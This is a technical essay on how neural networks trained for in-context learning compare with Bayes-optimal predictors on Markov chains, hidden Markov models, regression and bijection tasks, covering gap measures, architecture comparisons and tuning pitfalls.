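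In an order-$k$ chain, the next symbol depends on the last $k$ symbols. The same formula applies, with separate counts for each string of $k$ symbols, but an alphabet of $d$ symbols has $d^k$ such strings. With 10 symbols and $k=3$ there are 1,000, so in a sequence of 300 symbols the current string usually hasn't appeared before, and the optimal forecast is then uniform. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) also uses a prior that draws the row for each long context as a random variation on the row for the same context without its oldest symbol. If the symbols were words, the rows for "old cat" and "young cat" would both resemble the row for "cat", so seeing what follows one would help predict what follows the other. No simple formula gives the optimum for this prior, so the paper compares its networks with standard smoothing methods, which a network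 can beat without being optimal.

### Hidden Markov models

In a hidden Markov model, the predictor sees only the symbols that the state emits, not the state itself. Let $T(s\mid s')$ be the probability of moving from state $s'$ to state $s$, and $E(o\mid s)$ the probability that state $s$ emits symbol $o$. The forward algorithm maintains a belief $b_t(s)$, the probability of state $s$ given the first $t$ symbols. For each new symbol it allows for a possible change of state, then reweights the states by how probable each makes the symbol:

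$$b_t(s)\propto E(o_t\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s\mid s')\,b_{t-1}(s'),\qquad P(o_{t+1}\mid o_{1:t})=\sum_{s}E(o_{t+1}\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s\mid s')\,b_t(s').$$

Suppose there are two states, A and B, equally likely at the start. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.3. If the first symbol is a 1, the belief in A becomes

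$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.3}=0.727.$$

The state may change before the next symbol, so the probability that the next symbol comes from A is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. The probability that it is a 1 is then 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3 = 0.641.

The order of the symbols matters here, so counting them is not enough. The probability that the next symbol is 1 is 0.502 after a 1 and then a 0, but 0.553 after a 0 and then a 1, because the more recent symbol is more informative about the present state. The statistic to track is the belief, meaning the probabilities of the possible present states, which takes one number for two states and four for five. The problem therefore requires the skill of tracking a state that changes.

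The belief and the forecast are easy to confuse when comparing a network with the optimum. In the example, the belief of 0.727 has an entropy of 0.845 bits, and the forecast of 0.641 has an entropy of 0.942 bits. Agarwal and colleagues use the forecast to define their comparison in the theoretical part of the paper, but use the belief when they describe the experiment.

### Linear regression

Regression problems have numbers in place of symbols. For each sequence, the program draws a hidden vector $w$ of $d$ weights from a standard normal distribution. The network sees inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i=w\cdot x_i+\text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, and predicts the output for a new input $x$. Let $X$ be the matrix with the inputs as rows and $y$ the vector of outputs. The posterior over $w$ is normal, with mean and covariance

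$$m=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,\qquad \Sigma=\sigma^2(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}.$$

The posterior mean $m$ is the solution of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The optimal forecast is a normal distribution with mean $m\cdot x$ and variance $\sigma^2+x^\top\Sigma x$. With one weight, a noise variance of 0.25 and a single example where $x=1$ and $y=2$, the weight has posterior mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. For a new input of 1, the forecast has mean 1.6 and variance 0.45. For an input of 3, it has mean 4.8 and variance 2.05. The variance is larger because any error in the weight is multiplied by three.

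The predictor has to track $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$, which together contain 9 distinct numbers for 3 weights and 230 for 20 weights. Garg and colleagues used no noise, so the ridge solution reduces to ordinary least squares. They scored only the squared error, which tests whether the network gets the mean right. To test the variance as well, the experimenter has to score the whole distribution.

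Agarwal and colleagues did so by dividing the range from −5 to 5 into 41 bins and having the network predict the output's bin. They write that this range covers more than 99.9% of the predictive mass, but with their stated settings (three weights, standard normal inputs and a noise variance of 0.25), about 1.5% of outputs should fall outside it. This is a minor problem, but the reference has to treat those outputs the same way the training data does.

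### Markov chains with shared structure

When the rows of a Markov chain are independent, knowing what follows A doesn't help predict what follows B. Feder and Urbanke designed sources with dependent rows, where it does help. They draw rows from a distribution with a parameter $L$, the depth. To generate a row, they draw $L$ probability vectors uniformly at random, multiply them entry by entry and rescale the result to sum to one. Depth 0 gives a uniform row, depth 1 gives the Dirichlet distribution with every $\alpha_j=1$, and greater depths concentrate the probability on a few symbols. The paper has four basic sources besides the coins.

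- In the product source with a known encoding, each of 64 tokens stands for a pair $(u,v)$ of coordinates with eight values each. Each coordinate follows its own Markov chain, so the probability of the next pair is the product of two transition probabilities, one per coordinate. The optimal predictor keeps counts for each coordinate and multiplies the two forecasts. It has 112 free probabilities to learn, compared with 4,032 for an arbitrary 64-symbol chain.
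- The product source with a hidden encoding has 16 tokens, for pairs of a two-valued and an eight-valued coordinate. A new random table assigns tokens to pairs in every sequence, so the predictor has to work out which tokens belong together.
- The uniform-base source has 64 tokens and independent rows that share only their depth. It is a control, because one row tells the predictor almost nothing about another.
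- In the shared-base source, also with 64 tokens, some tokens are more popular than others throughout the sequence. The popularities $q$ follow Zipf's law, in which the token of rank $r$ has a probability proportional to $r^{-a}$. The program draws the exponent $a$ and the ranking afresh for each sequence, and each row is $T(y\mid x)\propto q_y V_x(y)$, where $V_x$ is a random vector of the shared depth.

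The difference between the last two sources is clearest when a token appears for the first time and the predictor has no counts for its row. The optimal forecast is then uniform with the uniform base, but with the shared base it can still favor tokens that have been common elsewhere in the sequence. Predicting well with the shared base therefore requires using what happened in one context to predict in another.

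### Mixtures of families

In all these problems the network can learn during training what type of source to expect. A mixture removes this advantage by drawing the family at random too. If $\pi_f$ is the prior probability of family $f$, $Q_f(x)$ the probability it gives to the whole sequence so far, and $p_f$ its own optimal forecast, then

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_f w_f(x)\,p_f(y\mid x),\qquad w_f(x)=\frac{\pi_f\,Q_f(x)}{\sum_g \pi_g\,Q_g(x)}.$$

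Feder and Urbanke trained networks on an equal mixture of their three 64-symbol families. Not knowing the family adds at most $\log_2 3=1.585$ bits to the optimal predictor's total log loss over a sequence of any length.

Dalal and colleagues give an example that can be worked through by hand. Half the sequences use an arbitrary bijection of the numbers 0 to 15, and half use a rotation, which adds a fixed number to every input and wraps around after 15. There are 16 rotations and about $2\times10^{13}$ bijections. If the first $k$ input-output pairs all fit the same rotation, the odds in favor of a rotation are $15!/(16-k)!$ to 1. The first pair doesn't change the odds, because any pair fits some rotation. The odds are 15 to 1 after the second pair and 210 to 1 after the third, so the probability of a rotation rises from 0.5 to 0.938 to 0.995. The uncertainty about the fourth output is then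 0.056 bits, compared with 3.7 bits for a predictor that allows only arbitrary bijections.

Nobody had to add a preference for simple explanations. The rotation family gains because it spreads its probability over fewer mappings. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, studied the same effect with Markov chains of order 1 and order 3, where every order-1 chain is also a special case of an order-3 chain. For long sequences of length $n$ they approximate the weights by

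$$\ln Q_s(x)\approx \text{best log likelihood of order } s-\frac{d^s(d-1)}{2}\ln n,$$

so the higher order has to fit much better to overcome its larger penalty. The exact weights follow from the same counts that the forecasts use, so there is no need to rely on the approximation in short sequences.

Their regression version mixes weight vectors of full dimension $d$ with vectors whose second half is zero. With $d=20$ and no noise, ten weights can fit any ten examples exactly, but they generally can't fit an eleventh if the data came from a full-dimensional vector. The eleventh example therefore reveals which kind of vector generated the data. An experimenter who wants to watch the belief shift gradually can add noise.

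A preference for simple explanations also depends on the training mixture. When Deora and colleagues trained networks only on order-3 chains, the networks used order-3 statistics even on order-1 sequences, as the optimal predictor for that prior would.

### What the network is given

The same family can pose quite different problems, depending on what the network has to infer, and hidden Markov models have been used to pose three. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) generated all the training sequences from one fixed hidden Markov model. The network could store the transition and emission probabilities in its parameters and had to infer only the current state. Agarwal and colleagues' network had to read new probabilities from a header in every sequence and apply the forward algorithm to them. In *Pre-trained Large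 Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave language models only the stream of symbols, so they had to infer both the probabilities and the state. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes predictions in this setting as approaching the optimum as the context grows.

The optimum for the third version is hard to compute. One exact method sums over every path the hidden state could have taken, which for five states and 20 symbols means $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, paths. Even a perfect network would do worse than the forward algorithm run with the true probabilities, so using that algorithm as the reference would measure a network's regret rather than its gap to Bayes.

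A small oversight can cause the same error. Agarwal and colleagues also draw the initial state probabilities at random, but the header they describe contains only the transition and emission probabilities. If the header does omit the initial probabilities, the right reference starts from equal probabilities, which are the average over the random draws, rather than the ones the program drew.

Listing information in the input also doesn't guarantee that a network can use it. Dalal and colleagues gave the 16 numbers in the rotation task new arbitrary names in every sequence, with a header that gave their order. This doesn't affect the optimal predictor, but the network's uncertainty was off by 1.28 bits on average, compared with 0.12 when it saw the numbers themselves. When the arbitrary names stayed the same in every sequence, the error was only 0.009 bits, so changing the names caused the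 trouble. Networks had no such trouble with involutions, which are mappings where $f(f(x))=x$, because recognizing them doesn't require arithmetic. The choice of tokens can therefore change which skill a task tests without changing the optimum.

### Fresh sources or a finite pool

Most of these experiments draw a new source for every sequence. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that, by doing this, Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited data. An experimenter can instead draw a pool of $M$ sources once and reuse them throughout training. The pool is then the real prior, and the optimal forecast is the posterior predictive, with a sum over the $M$ sources. The two-coin problem has a pool of two sources. Experimenters can evaluate the sum whenever they can compute the probability of a sequence under each source, even for families like the hidden Markov models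 with unknown probabilities.

A network trained on a pool of sources can be compared with two optimal predictors, one for the pool and one for the family the pool came from. The pool's predictor identifies which stored source is producing the sequence, while the family's predictor estimates a source it has not seen before. The size of the pool partly determines which predictor the trained network comes closer to.

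### The cost of computing the optimum

| Problem | What the optimal predictor tracks | Work for one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Random bijection | Outputs already used | Count them |
| Markov chain, independent rows | What followed the current symbol | One division per symbol |
| Hidden Markov model with $S$ states, probabilities given | Belief over the states | About $S^2$ multiplications |
| Regression with $d$ weights | $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ | Solve $d$ linear equations |
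| Product source, hidden encoding | All transition counts | Sum over 259,459,200 encodings |
| Shared-base source | All transition counts and the first token | Random sampling, with some error |

For the hidden-encoding source, the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of tokens. There are 16! ways to assign 16 tokens to 16 pairs, but renaming the values of a coordinate changes nothing, which leaves $16!/(2!\,8!)=259{,}459{,}200$ distinct encodings. For each one, the optimal predictor decodes the sequence, multiplies two add-one forecasts and weights the result by the probability of the sequence under that encoding. A computer can do this exactly. If Feder and Urbanke had hidden the encoding of their 64-token source, the calculation would have involved about $4\times10^{79}$ encodings.

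The number of encodings also limits the optimal predictor's total extra loss over a predictor that has the table to $\log_2 259{,}459{,}200=27.95$ bits. Feder and Urbanke measured a loss of 27.50 bits over 1,024 predictions, which is close to that limit.

For the shared-base source, the predictor would have to sum over 64! rankings of the tokens, which is infeasible. So for most context lengths, Feder and Urbanke estimated the optimum by sampling rankings and exponents in proportion to their posterior probability. They ran the calculation twice for every sequence with different random seeds, and accepted an average only if its estimated numerical error was below a third of 0.01 bits. The largest error bound was 0.0023 bits. Any sampled reference needs a check like this, because an error of 0.005 bits in the reference could account for a measured gap of the same size.

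### Is memorization impossible?

Agarwal and colleagues describe their wind tunnels as settings where "memorization is provably impossible". For bijections, they argue that training covers a negligible fraction of the $20!\approx2.4\times10^{18}$ possibilities. The paper reports $10^5$ training samples, but its stated protocol of 150,000 steps with 64 fresh sequences each gives 9.6 million. Even with the larger number, the chance that training included a given test bijection is about four in a trillion.

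The discrepancy still matters because it affects whether the network could have stored all the bijections. Specifying a bijection of 20 symbols takes 61 bits. A network with 2.67 million 32-bit parameters has 85 million bits, so in principle it could store a hundred thousand bijections, which take 6.1 million bits, but not 9.6 million, which take 586 million. If the program had reused $10^5$ bijections for 150,000 steps, the experiment would have had a finite pool, with each bijection appearing about 96 times.

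Either way, the network cannot solve the test by recalling the mapping. But early in a sequence, it may well have processed the same situation before. Before the second output, the network has received one pair and one further input. There are only 7,600 such situations, and each occurred about 1,260 times in 9.6 million sequences. For the third output, there are 2.6 million possible situations, which occurred about four times each. Most situations are new only from the fourth output onwards.

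The number of possible sources is also a poor measure of how hard it would be to store the answers. A coin's bias can take infinitely many values, but over 256 tosses only 32,896 pairs of head and tail counts can precede a forecast, and a network could store the right forecast for each. For bijections, the optimal forecast depends only on which outputs have been used, and 20 outputs have about a million subsets. Before the eleventh pair there are 184,756 possible sets, each of which came up about 52 times in training. A network that could reliably recognize the set would already have solved most of the problem, so using such a table would hardly be a shortcut, but the size of 20! doesn't rule it out. Agarwal and colleagues count more than $10^{40}$ hidden Markov models, but that number doesn't rule out stored answers either, because many of the models are so similar that their optimal forecasts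 barely differ.

A network trained on fresh sources can learn the family they come from, even when the number of sources is huge. In the bijection task, no single sequence proves that outputs never repeat, so the network can learn this only from millions of sequences. Once it has, it will rule out a used output after a single pair. The optimal predictor does the same because the experimenter put the rule into its prior. So when a network matches the optimum on new bijections, it has inferred the mapping from the sequence, but it learned in training that the mapping is one-to-one.

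## Measuring a model's distance from the optimum

An experimenter who has the optimal forecasts must still choose how to compare a network with them. Regret and the gap to Bayes compare losses. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the two forecasts in full, while entropy error compares only how uncertain they are. A network can score nearly perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

### Regret and the gap to Bayes

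Let $P_\theta$ be the true source, $p$ the optimal predictor and $q$ the network. If $x$ is the first $t$ tokens and $y$ the next one, the network's regret and its gap to Bayes are

$$r_q(t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad \Delta(t)=r_q(t)-r_p(t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Regret alone is a poor guide to the network's quality, because even the optimal predictor has some regret while it learns the source. In one of Feder and Urbanke's tests on the shared-base source, the optimal predictor had a regret of 1.16 bits after 256 tokens. An eight-layer transformer's regret differed from this by 0.001 bits, well within the margin of error.

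The gap removes that cost. If the test sources come from the training prior, it equals the expected divergence of $q$ from $p$, so it cannot be negative. But experimenters often test on sources they have chosen themselves, such as fair coins only. Let $p'$ be the predictor that would be optimal for the sources in the test. The next token then has the distribution $p'(\cdot\mid x)$, and the gap becomes

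$$\Delta(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(p'\,\|\,q)-D(p'\,\|\,p)\big],$$

where $D(a\,\|\,b)$ is the divergence of $b$ from $a$. This is negative whenever $q$ is closer to $p'$ than $p$ is. For example, take a network that has learned nothing and always gives heads a probability of 0.5. On coins with uniformly distributed biases, its expected loss on the second toss is 0.082 bits higher than that of Laplace's rule. On fair coins it is 0.085 bits lower.

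The same thing happens with mixtures of families. Feder and Urbanke trained a two-layer transformer on an equal mixture of three families and measured its total gap over the first four predictions. In one run, the gap was −0.027 bits on sequences from the uniform-base family, three standard errors below zero, but 0.105 bits on the shared-base family. The average over all three families was 0.034 bits. A network that gives one family too much weight gains on that family's sequences but loses more on the others, so only the average over the prior measures its distance from the optimum.

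Sampling noise can also make an estimated gap negative. On 4,096 sequences of coin tosses, one transformer's estimated total gap over 256 predictions was −0.0002 bits, with a standard error of 0.0014. The estimate is noisy because it depends on which tokens happened to come next. With the full forecasts of both the model and the optimal predictor, an experimenter can instead compute the divergence at each step, which averages exactly over the possible next tokens. For the same network, Feder and Urbanke got an average divergence of 0.000012 bits, with an uncertainty of about 3%.

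### Comparing whole forecasts

Divergence depends on direction: the gap equals $D(p\,\|\,q)$, whereas $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite if the network gives any probability to a token that the optimum excludes. For new inputs in the bijection task, Agarwal and colleagues report a divergence of 0.00082 nats (0.0012 bits) and label it $D(q\,\|\,p)$. But a transformer's final step gives every token some probability, including outputs already used, so the exact value would be infinite. They must have treated the excluded outputs specially or computed $D(p\,\|\,q)$ instead, and anyone comparing results with theirs would need to know which.

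Their main measure is entropy error, the average absolute difference between the entropies of the two forecasts. It ignores which tokens the probability goes to. The forecasts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) both have an entropy of 1.157 bits, so the entropy error is zero. If the first is optimal and the second is the network's, the divergence is

$$0.7\log_2\frac{0.7}{0.1}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.2}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.7}=1.68\text{ bits}.$$

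A network that simply gave all three tokens equal probability would have a divergence of only 0.43 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that different forecasts can have the same entropy, but argue that the structure of their tasks leaves little room for this. They are nearly right about bijections, where the optimal forecast is uniform over the unused outputs and no other forecast limited to those outputs has the same entropy. The argument is wrong for hidden Markov models, since shuffling the probabilities among the five states changes the forecast but not its entropy.

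They therefore also compared the full distributions, but their figures for hidden Markov models are inconsistent. The reported average total variation distance is 0.018, meaning that 1.8 percentage points of probability would have to move to turn one forecast into the other. The reported average divergence $D$ is 0.00011 nats, so by Pinsker's inequality the distance can be at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, or 0.0074. The distance is also hard to reconcile with the reported entropy error of 0.000075 bits. Moving 1.8 percentage points from one outcome to another that is half as likely changes the entropy by about 0.018 bits, over 200 times the reported error.

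### Positions, paired differences and reference predictors

A network's errors are rarely spread evenly over a sequence. On the product source with a hidden encoding, Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer transformers had a gap of 0.002 bits after 1,024 tokens, but 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256. They suggest that the middle of the sequence is hardest because the optimal predictor's belief over the encodings is only partly settled there, whereas it is nearly flat at the start and nearly settled at the end. Over all 1,024 predictions the gaps averaged about 0.009 bits, roughly four times the final value. Plotting the gap at every position avoids the risk of reporting only a position where it is small.

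A comparison of two predictors is much more precise when both are tested on the same sequences, because loss varies far more from sequence to sequence than between two good predictors on the same sequence. In the shared-base test, the optimal regret averaged 1.16 bits over 256 sequences, with a standard error of 0.057 bits. But Feder and Urbanke subtracted one predictor's loss from the other's on each sequence and then averaged the differences, which had a standard error of just 0.002 bits. With separate test sets, they would have needed about 2,000 times as many sequences to get the same precision.

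One way to judge whether a gap of, say, 0.1 bits is large is to compute the loss of a predictor that is optimal except that it ignores part of the structure. For the hidden encoding, Feder and Urbanke used a Bayesian predictor that treats the 16 tokens as an ordinary Markov chain with independent rows and never considers that they stand for pairs. Its regret after 1,024 tokens is 0.124 bits, compared with 0.038 for the optimal predictor, so discovering the pairs lowers the loss by 0.086 bits per token at that point.

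### Learning curves for a hidden encoding

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret in run 1 (bits) | Regret in run 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 0.5 million parameters | 6.4 million | 0.143 | 0.134 |
| 2 layers, 0.5 million parameters | 25.6 million | 0.128 | 0.120 |
| 4 layers, 3.4 million parameters | 6.4 million | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| 4 layers, 3.4 million parameters | 25.6 million | 0.107 | 0.056 |
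| 8 layers, 25.8 million parameters | 25.6 million | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Bayesian, ignoring the pairs | – | 0.124 | 0.124 |
| Bayes-optimal | – | 0.038 | 0.038 |

With the smaller amount of training, the two-layer transformers did worse than the predictor that ignores the pairs, so their regret gives no evidence that they had found the structure. The eight-layer transformers covered 97% to 98% of the distance between the two Bayesian predictors, so they must have been using the structure. The cases just below 0.124 are less clear, because the simpler Bayesian predictor assumes that every possible row is equally likely. A network could beat it slightly by learning what the rows typically look like, without working out which tokens belong together.

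Smaller networks do well when the structure is visible in the tokens. With a known encoding, the two-layer transformer's largest gap at any tested position was 0.124 bits, and four layers reduced it to 0.044 and 0.049 bits in two runs with the same number of training sequences. For this source, Feder and Urbanke also measured the difference in tokens, by comparing how much context each predictor needs to reach a given regret. In one setting, the optimal predictor first reached a regret of 0.1 bits at 725 tokens and the transformer at 862. In six of twelve such comparisons, both reached the target at the same tested length, and in the other six the transformer needed about 20% more tokens.

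Transformers needed more layers and more training on the shared-base source, as they did on the hidden encoding. After 64 tokens, two-layer transformers had gaps from the optimum as large as 0.220 bits, while eight-layer transformers with four times the training stayed below 0.007 bits.

### The wind-tunnel results

Agarwal and colleagues report their results for bijections and hidden Markov models as entropy errors. On 2,000 new bijections of 20 symbols, a six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters had an error of 0.003 bits. They say this is below single-precision rounding noise, but that noise would be thousands of times smaller than 0.003 bits. On hidden Markov models with five states and five symbols, with 20 predictions per sequence, the transformer's error was 0.000075 bits.

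For regression, divergence from the optimal forecast was measured directly. After six examples of a function with three weights, it was 0.049 bits for a four-layer transformer with 857,000 parameters and 0.32 bits for a multilayer perceptron of similar size.

The paper adds a recall task to test retrieval on its own. Each sequence lists cues with their targets, and the model must then give the targets of three of the cues, choosing from 256 possible targets. The score is accuracy, because the optimal predictor always assigns probability 1 to the correct target. The paper gives the number of pairs as 16 in one place and 64 in another, but the stated sequence length of 137 tokens fits 64.

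They then compared four architectures, using the same training settings for all four within each task. The recurrent networks were somewhat larger than the transformers. On the first two tasks, Mamba had 3.77 million parameters and the LSTM had 4.77 million.

| Architecture | Bijections, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov models, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
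| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

The perceptron's 1.85 bits on bijections is the entropy error of a network that ignores the context and always spreads its forecast evenly over all 20 outputs, when the program draws each input at random, with repeats. If inputs never repeated, the error would be 1.11 bits. So the perceptron almost certainly learned nothing from the context, and the test apparently included repeated inputs. It is less clear whether the perceptron could have learned anything. The paper describes the design as giving it the whole context as input, but explains the recall results as if it processed each position separately, which would guarantee failure.

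On hidden Markov models, the LSTM and the perceptron had almost the same error. Both may have made a similar crude forecast, such as one that does not use the probabilities in the header.

### Reading a shortfall

A large gap can result from too little capacity, too little training, poor tuning or a limit of the architecture. A single training run usually isn't enough to tell which.

Feder and Urbanke propose a way to tell whether a network's gap from the optimum comes from limited capacity or too little training. The gap should shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training sequences if the network can represent the optimal predictor, and level off if it cannot. On the hidden encoding, quadrupling a two-layer transformer's training reduced its gap only from 0.105 to 0.091 bits, whereas doubling an eight-layer transformer's training reduced its gap from 0.0057 to 0.0024 bits.

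The contrast is suggestive, but the networks' learning rates also differed. The two-layer network did all its extra training at a tenth of its peak rate, which may have been too low for it to improve much more. The eight-layer network's rate was still about half its peak midway through training and fell steadily after that, and lowering the rate usually reduces loss by itself.

A model can finish training further from the optimum than its capacity requires. The two four-layer transformers had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting points and training sequences. After 25.6 million sequences, one had a gap of 0.069 bits and the other 0.019. Four layers are therefore enough for a gap of 0.019 bits, so something other than capacity caused the first run's larger gap. The standard errors across test sequences were below 0.001 bits in both runs, but they don't measure how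 much results vary between training runs.

Learning can also start late. In the rotation task of Dalal and colleagues, a transformer spent 80,000 training steps only ruling out outputs that had already been used, then suddenly learned to recognize rotations. If they had stopped training before then, they would have recorded a failure. They shortened the wait about fivefold by training on mostly rotations at first and gradually moving to an equal mixture.

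When names were arbitrary and changed in every sequence, the network never made this breakthrough. Its error stayed at 1.28 bits because it had learned only to rule out used outputs. A predictor that does this perfectly but never considers rotations would have an entropy error of 1.275 bits on an equal mixture of the two kinds of sequence. With 64 symbols instead of 16, the same calculation gives 2.29 bits, and the measured error was 2.30 bits.

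Dalal and colleagues then ruled out several explanations. Increasing the network from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters reduced the error only to 1.17 bits, and training a 25-million-parameter network for 500,000 steps left it at 1.28 bits. A network that only had to translate the arbitrary names into numbers reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. One that had to translate and then add reached only 18.6% in 150,000 steps, where chance was 6.25%, so the difficulty is evidently in combining the two skills. However, Dalal and colleagues used the same optimization settings for every network size, so they have not excluded poor tuning, particularly for the larger networks.

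Tuning can greatly affect how capable a model appears. According to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, an earlier study made Mamba look incapable of recall on long sequences because the learning rates it tried missed the narrow range in which Mamba learns recall.

The order of training examples can matter as much. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, a recurrent network had to recall one of four pairs after a long stretch of distracting tokens, and scored 2.1%, which is about chance. The same network scored 100% when training began with short distances and gradually lengthened them. Across ten starting points, this change raised the number of successful runs from one to seven. Each run either solved the task or failed outright, so the paper sensibly reports success rates rather than an average accuracy, which would not describe any individual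 run.

Some shortfalls remain after thorough tuning. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* found that a one-layer transformer stayed at chance on recall no matter how wide it was, while a two-layer transformer solved the task. This looks like a real but narrow limit of one-layer attention, since a single layer succeeded when given a short convolution, which mixes each token with its neighbors.

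### What the architecture ranking is worth

Agarwal and colleagues report two entropy errors for the transformer on the hidden Markov task, 0.000075 bits in the main experiment and 0.049 bits in the architecture comparison, which is about 650 times as large. According to a note in the paper, the main experiment used a "task-optimized" network and the comparison used a "smaller" one matched for parameters, but the note lists their sizes as 2.68 million and 2.7 million parameters. Those sizes may also be wrong, because the transformer described for this task has nine layers of width 256 with feed-forward layers of width 1,024, or about 7.1 million parameters.

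The gap between the two transformers, whatever its cause, is much larger than the gaps between architectures. Mamba's error of 0.024 bits is half that of the comparison transformer but 320 times that of the optimized one. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Mamba is better than a transformer at tracking a changing state, and explain why its mechanism suits the task. If their table had included the optimized transformer instead, it would have ranked above Mamba. Even the LSTM, which fails the task with an error of 0.411 bits, is only about eight times worse than the comparison transformer. If optimization can improve one architecture 650-fold, a comparison of models that were not separately optimized is weak evidence about which architecture is best. The table also gives the spread over five starting points for Mamba and the LSTM but not for the transformer.

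Separate evidence suggests that older recurrent networks can track a changing state. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) compares a simple one-layer recurrent network with transformers of one to seven layers on several kinds of hidden Markov model. The recurrent network learned faster than any of the transformers, and its final accuracy was at least as good on every task. On one hidden Markov model designed to be hard, the transformers failed even on short sequences.

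The two studies do not contradict each other. Hu and colleagues trained each network on a single fixed model, so the network had no header to read. The LSTM in the wind tunnel may therefore have had trouble with using the header rather than with updating a belief. Training the same LSTM on one fixed model could test this.

The LSTM's failure at recall does not clearly reflect a limit of the architecture either. Storing 64 cues with their targets takes about 1,024 bits. One LSTM layer of width 128 carries 256 numbers from step to step, or 8,192 bits at single precision, so the counting argument against small states does not apply.

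The successes in the table hold even if the networks that failed were poorly tuned. A transformer, a Mamba network and an LSTM can each rule out used outputs to within about 0.01 bits of the optimum, and a network without attention can track a hidden state to within about 0.02 bits. But until someone searches the settings for each architecture, claims such as "Mamba beats transformers at tracking" and "LSTMs cannot track" apply only to the training recipes used.

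### Why failures of small models need extra care

How extensive that search should be may depend on the model's size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of many sizes on text, using randomly chosen configurations of settings such as the learning rate. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations ended within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% among models with 134 million parameters.

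At those rates, four random configurations would include a near-best one 28% of the time for the small models and 73% of the time for the larger ones. A 95% chance of including one would require 37 configurations for the small models and 10 for the larger ones.

Lourie and colleagues then looked at how this affects scaling laws, which are formulas for how loss falls as parameters and data increase. They fitted a law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models of up to 268 million. With 4 configurations per size, no law was visible. With 64, a law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. They conclude that researchers have wrongly dismissed small models as unreliable when the problem was tuning.

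Their own comparison of two architectures shows how much work this takes. Transformers need normalization steps, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, and designers can put these steps before or after each main operation. They tried at least 128 configurations at each of three sizes, and putting the steps before worked better over the range they tested. Models with the steps after were harder to tune at every size, and many configurations got stuck at a clearly worse loss. A few runs of each design would not have reliably shown whether the second was worse or merely harder to train.

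These percentages come from experiments on text and depend on the range of settings searched. A researcher who starts from sensible defaults may do better than one who chooses at random. But solvable problems often demand more precision. In the hidden-encoding task, a network that ignores the pairs is within 0.09 bits of the optimum, so it would count as near the best by the 0.1-bit standard. The share of configurations that find the structure could therefore be much smaller than 7.9%.

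A small network's failure with one or two configurations is weak evidence about what networks of that size can do, and even weaker evidence about large ones, because more configurations work at larger sizes. For the same reason, small networks may also be capable of a skill that shows up only in larger ones. Good configurations may just have been easier to find for the larger networks.

Small networks at least take little compute to tune. A 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one graphics processor, and by Lourie and colleagues' estimate, a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 such runs. An experimenter who wants to report a failure can therefore search each architecture's learning rates until the best one lies well inside the range tried, repeat the best setting from many starting points, and confirm that the same code succeeds on an easier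 version of the task. Even if 37 random configurations all fail, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 8% of configurations in that range succeed. In the experiments on text, a similar share, 7.9%, came close to the best loss.

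## Testing a matching model under changed conditions

A network whose loss is close to the Bayesian predictor's may still compute its forecasts differently. Suppose a network is trained on the two coins that land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.8. The Bayesian predictor uses only the surplus of heads over tails. A cruder rule uses the proportion of heads, forecasting 0.2 when it is below 40%, 0.8 when it is above 60%, and gradually rising values in between. After a hundred tosses, almost every training sequence has a proportion outside that middle range, so the two rules almost always make the same forecasts and have nearly the same loss. But after 60 heads and 57 tails, the Bayesian predictor gives heads a probability of 0.79, while the cruder rule gives 0.54.

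To tell such rules apart, an experimenter needs sequences that training rarely or never produced. The experimenter changes only the test source and keeps the network's weights and the Bayesian predictor's family and prior fixed. The Bayesian predictor may no longer be optimal, but its forecasts are still well defined, so the experimenter can calculate its loss in advance and check whether the network has the same loss, even where that loss is high.

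Feder and Urbanke did this with a coin that lands heads 40% of the time. Tails keep pulling ahead, so the forecast of the two-coin predictor approaches 0.2 and stays there. Its regret approaches

$$0.4\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.2}+0.6\log_2\frac{0.6}{0.8}=0.151\text{ bits}.$$

After 256 tosses, the network trained on the two coins had a regret of 0.130 bits. It forecast better than the two-coin Bayesian predictor, which is evidence that it does not compute the two-coin posterior everywhere. When the bias switched from 0.2 to 0.8 after 128 tosses, the difference between the two reached 0.174 bits. A second network, trained on uniformly distributed biases, stayed within 0.009 bits of its own Bayesian predictor in the same tests.

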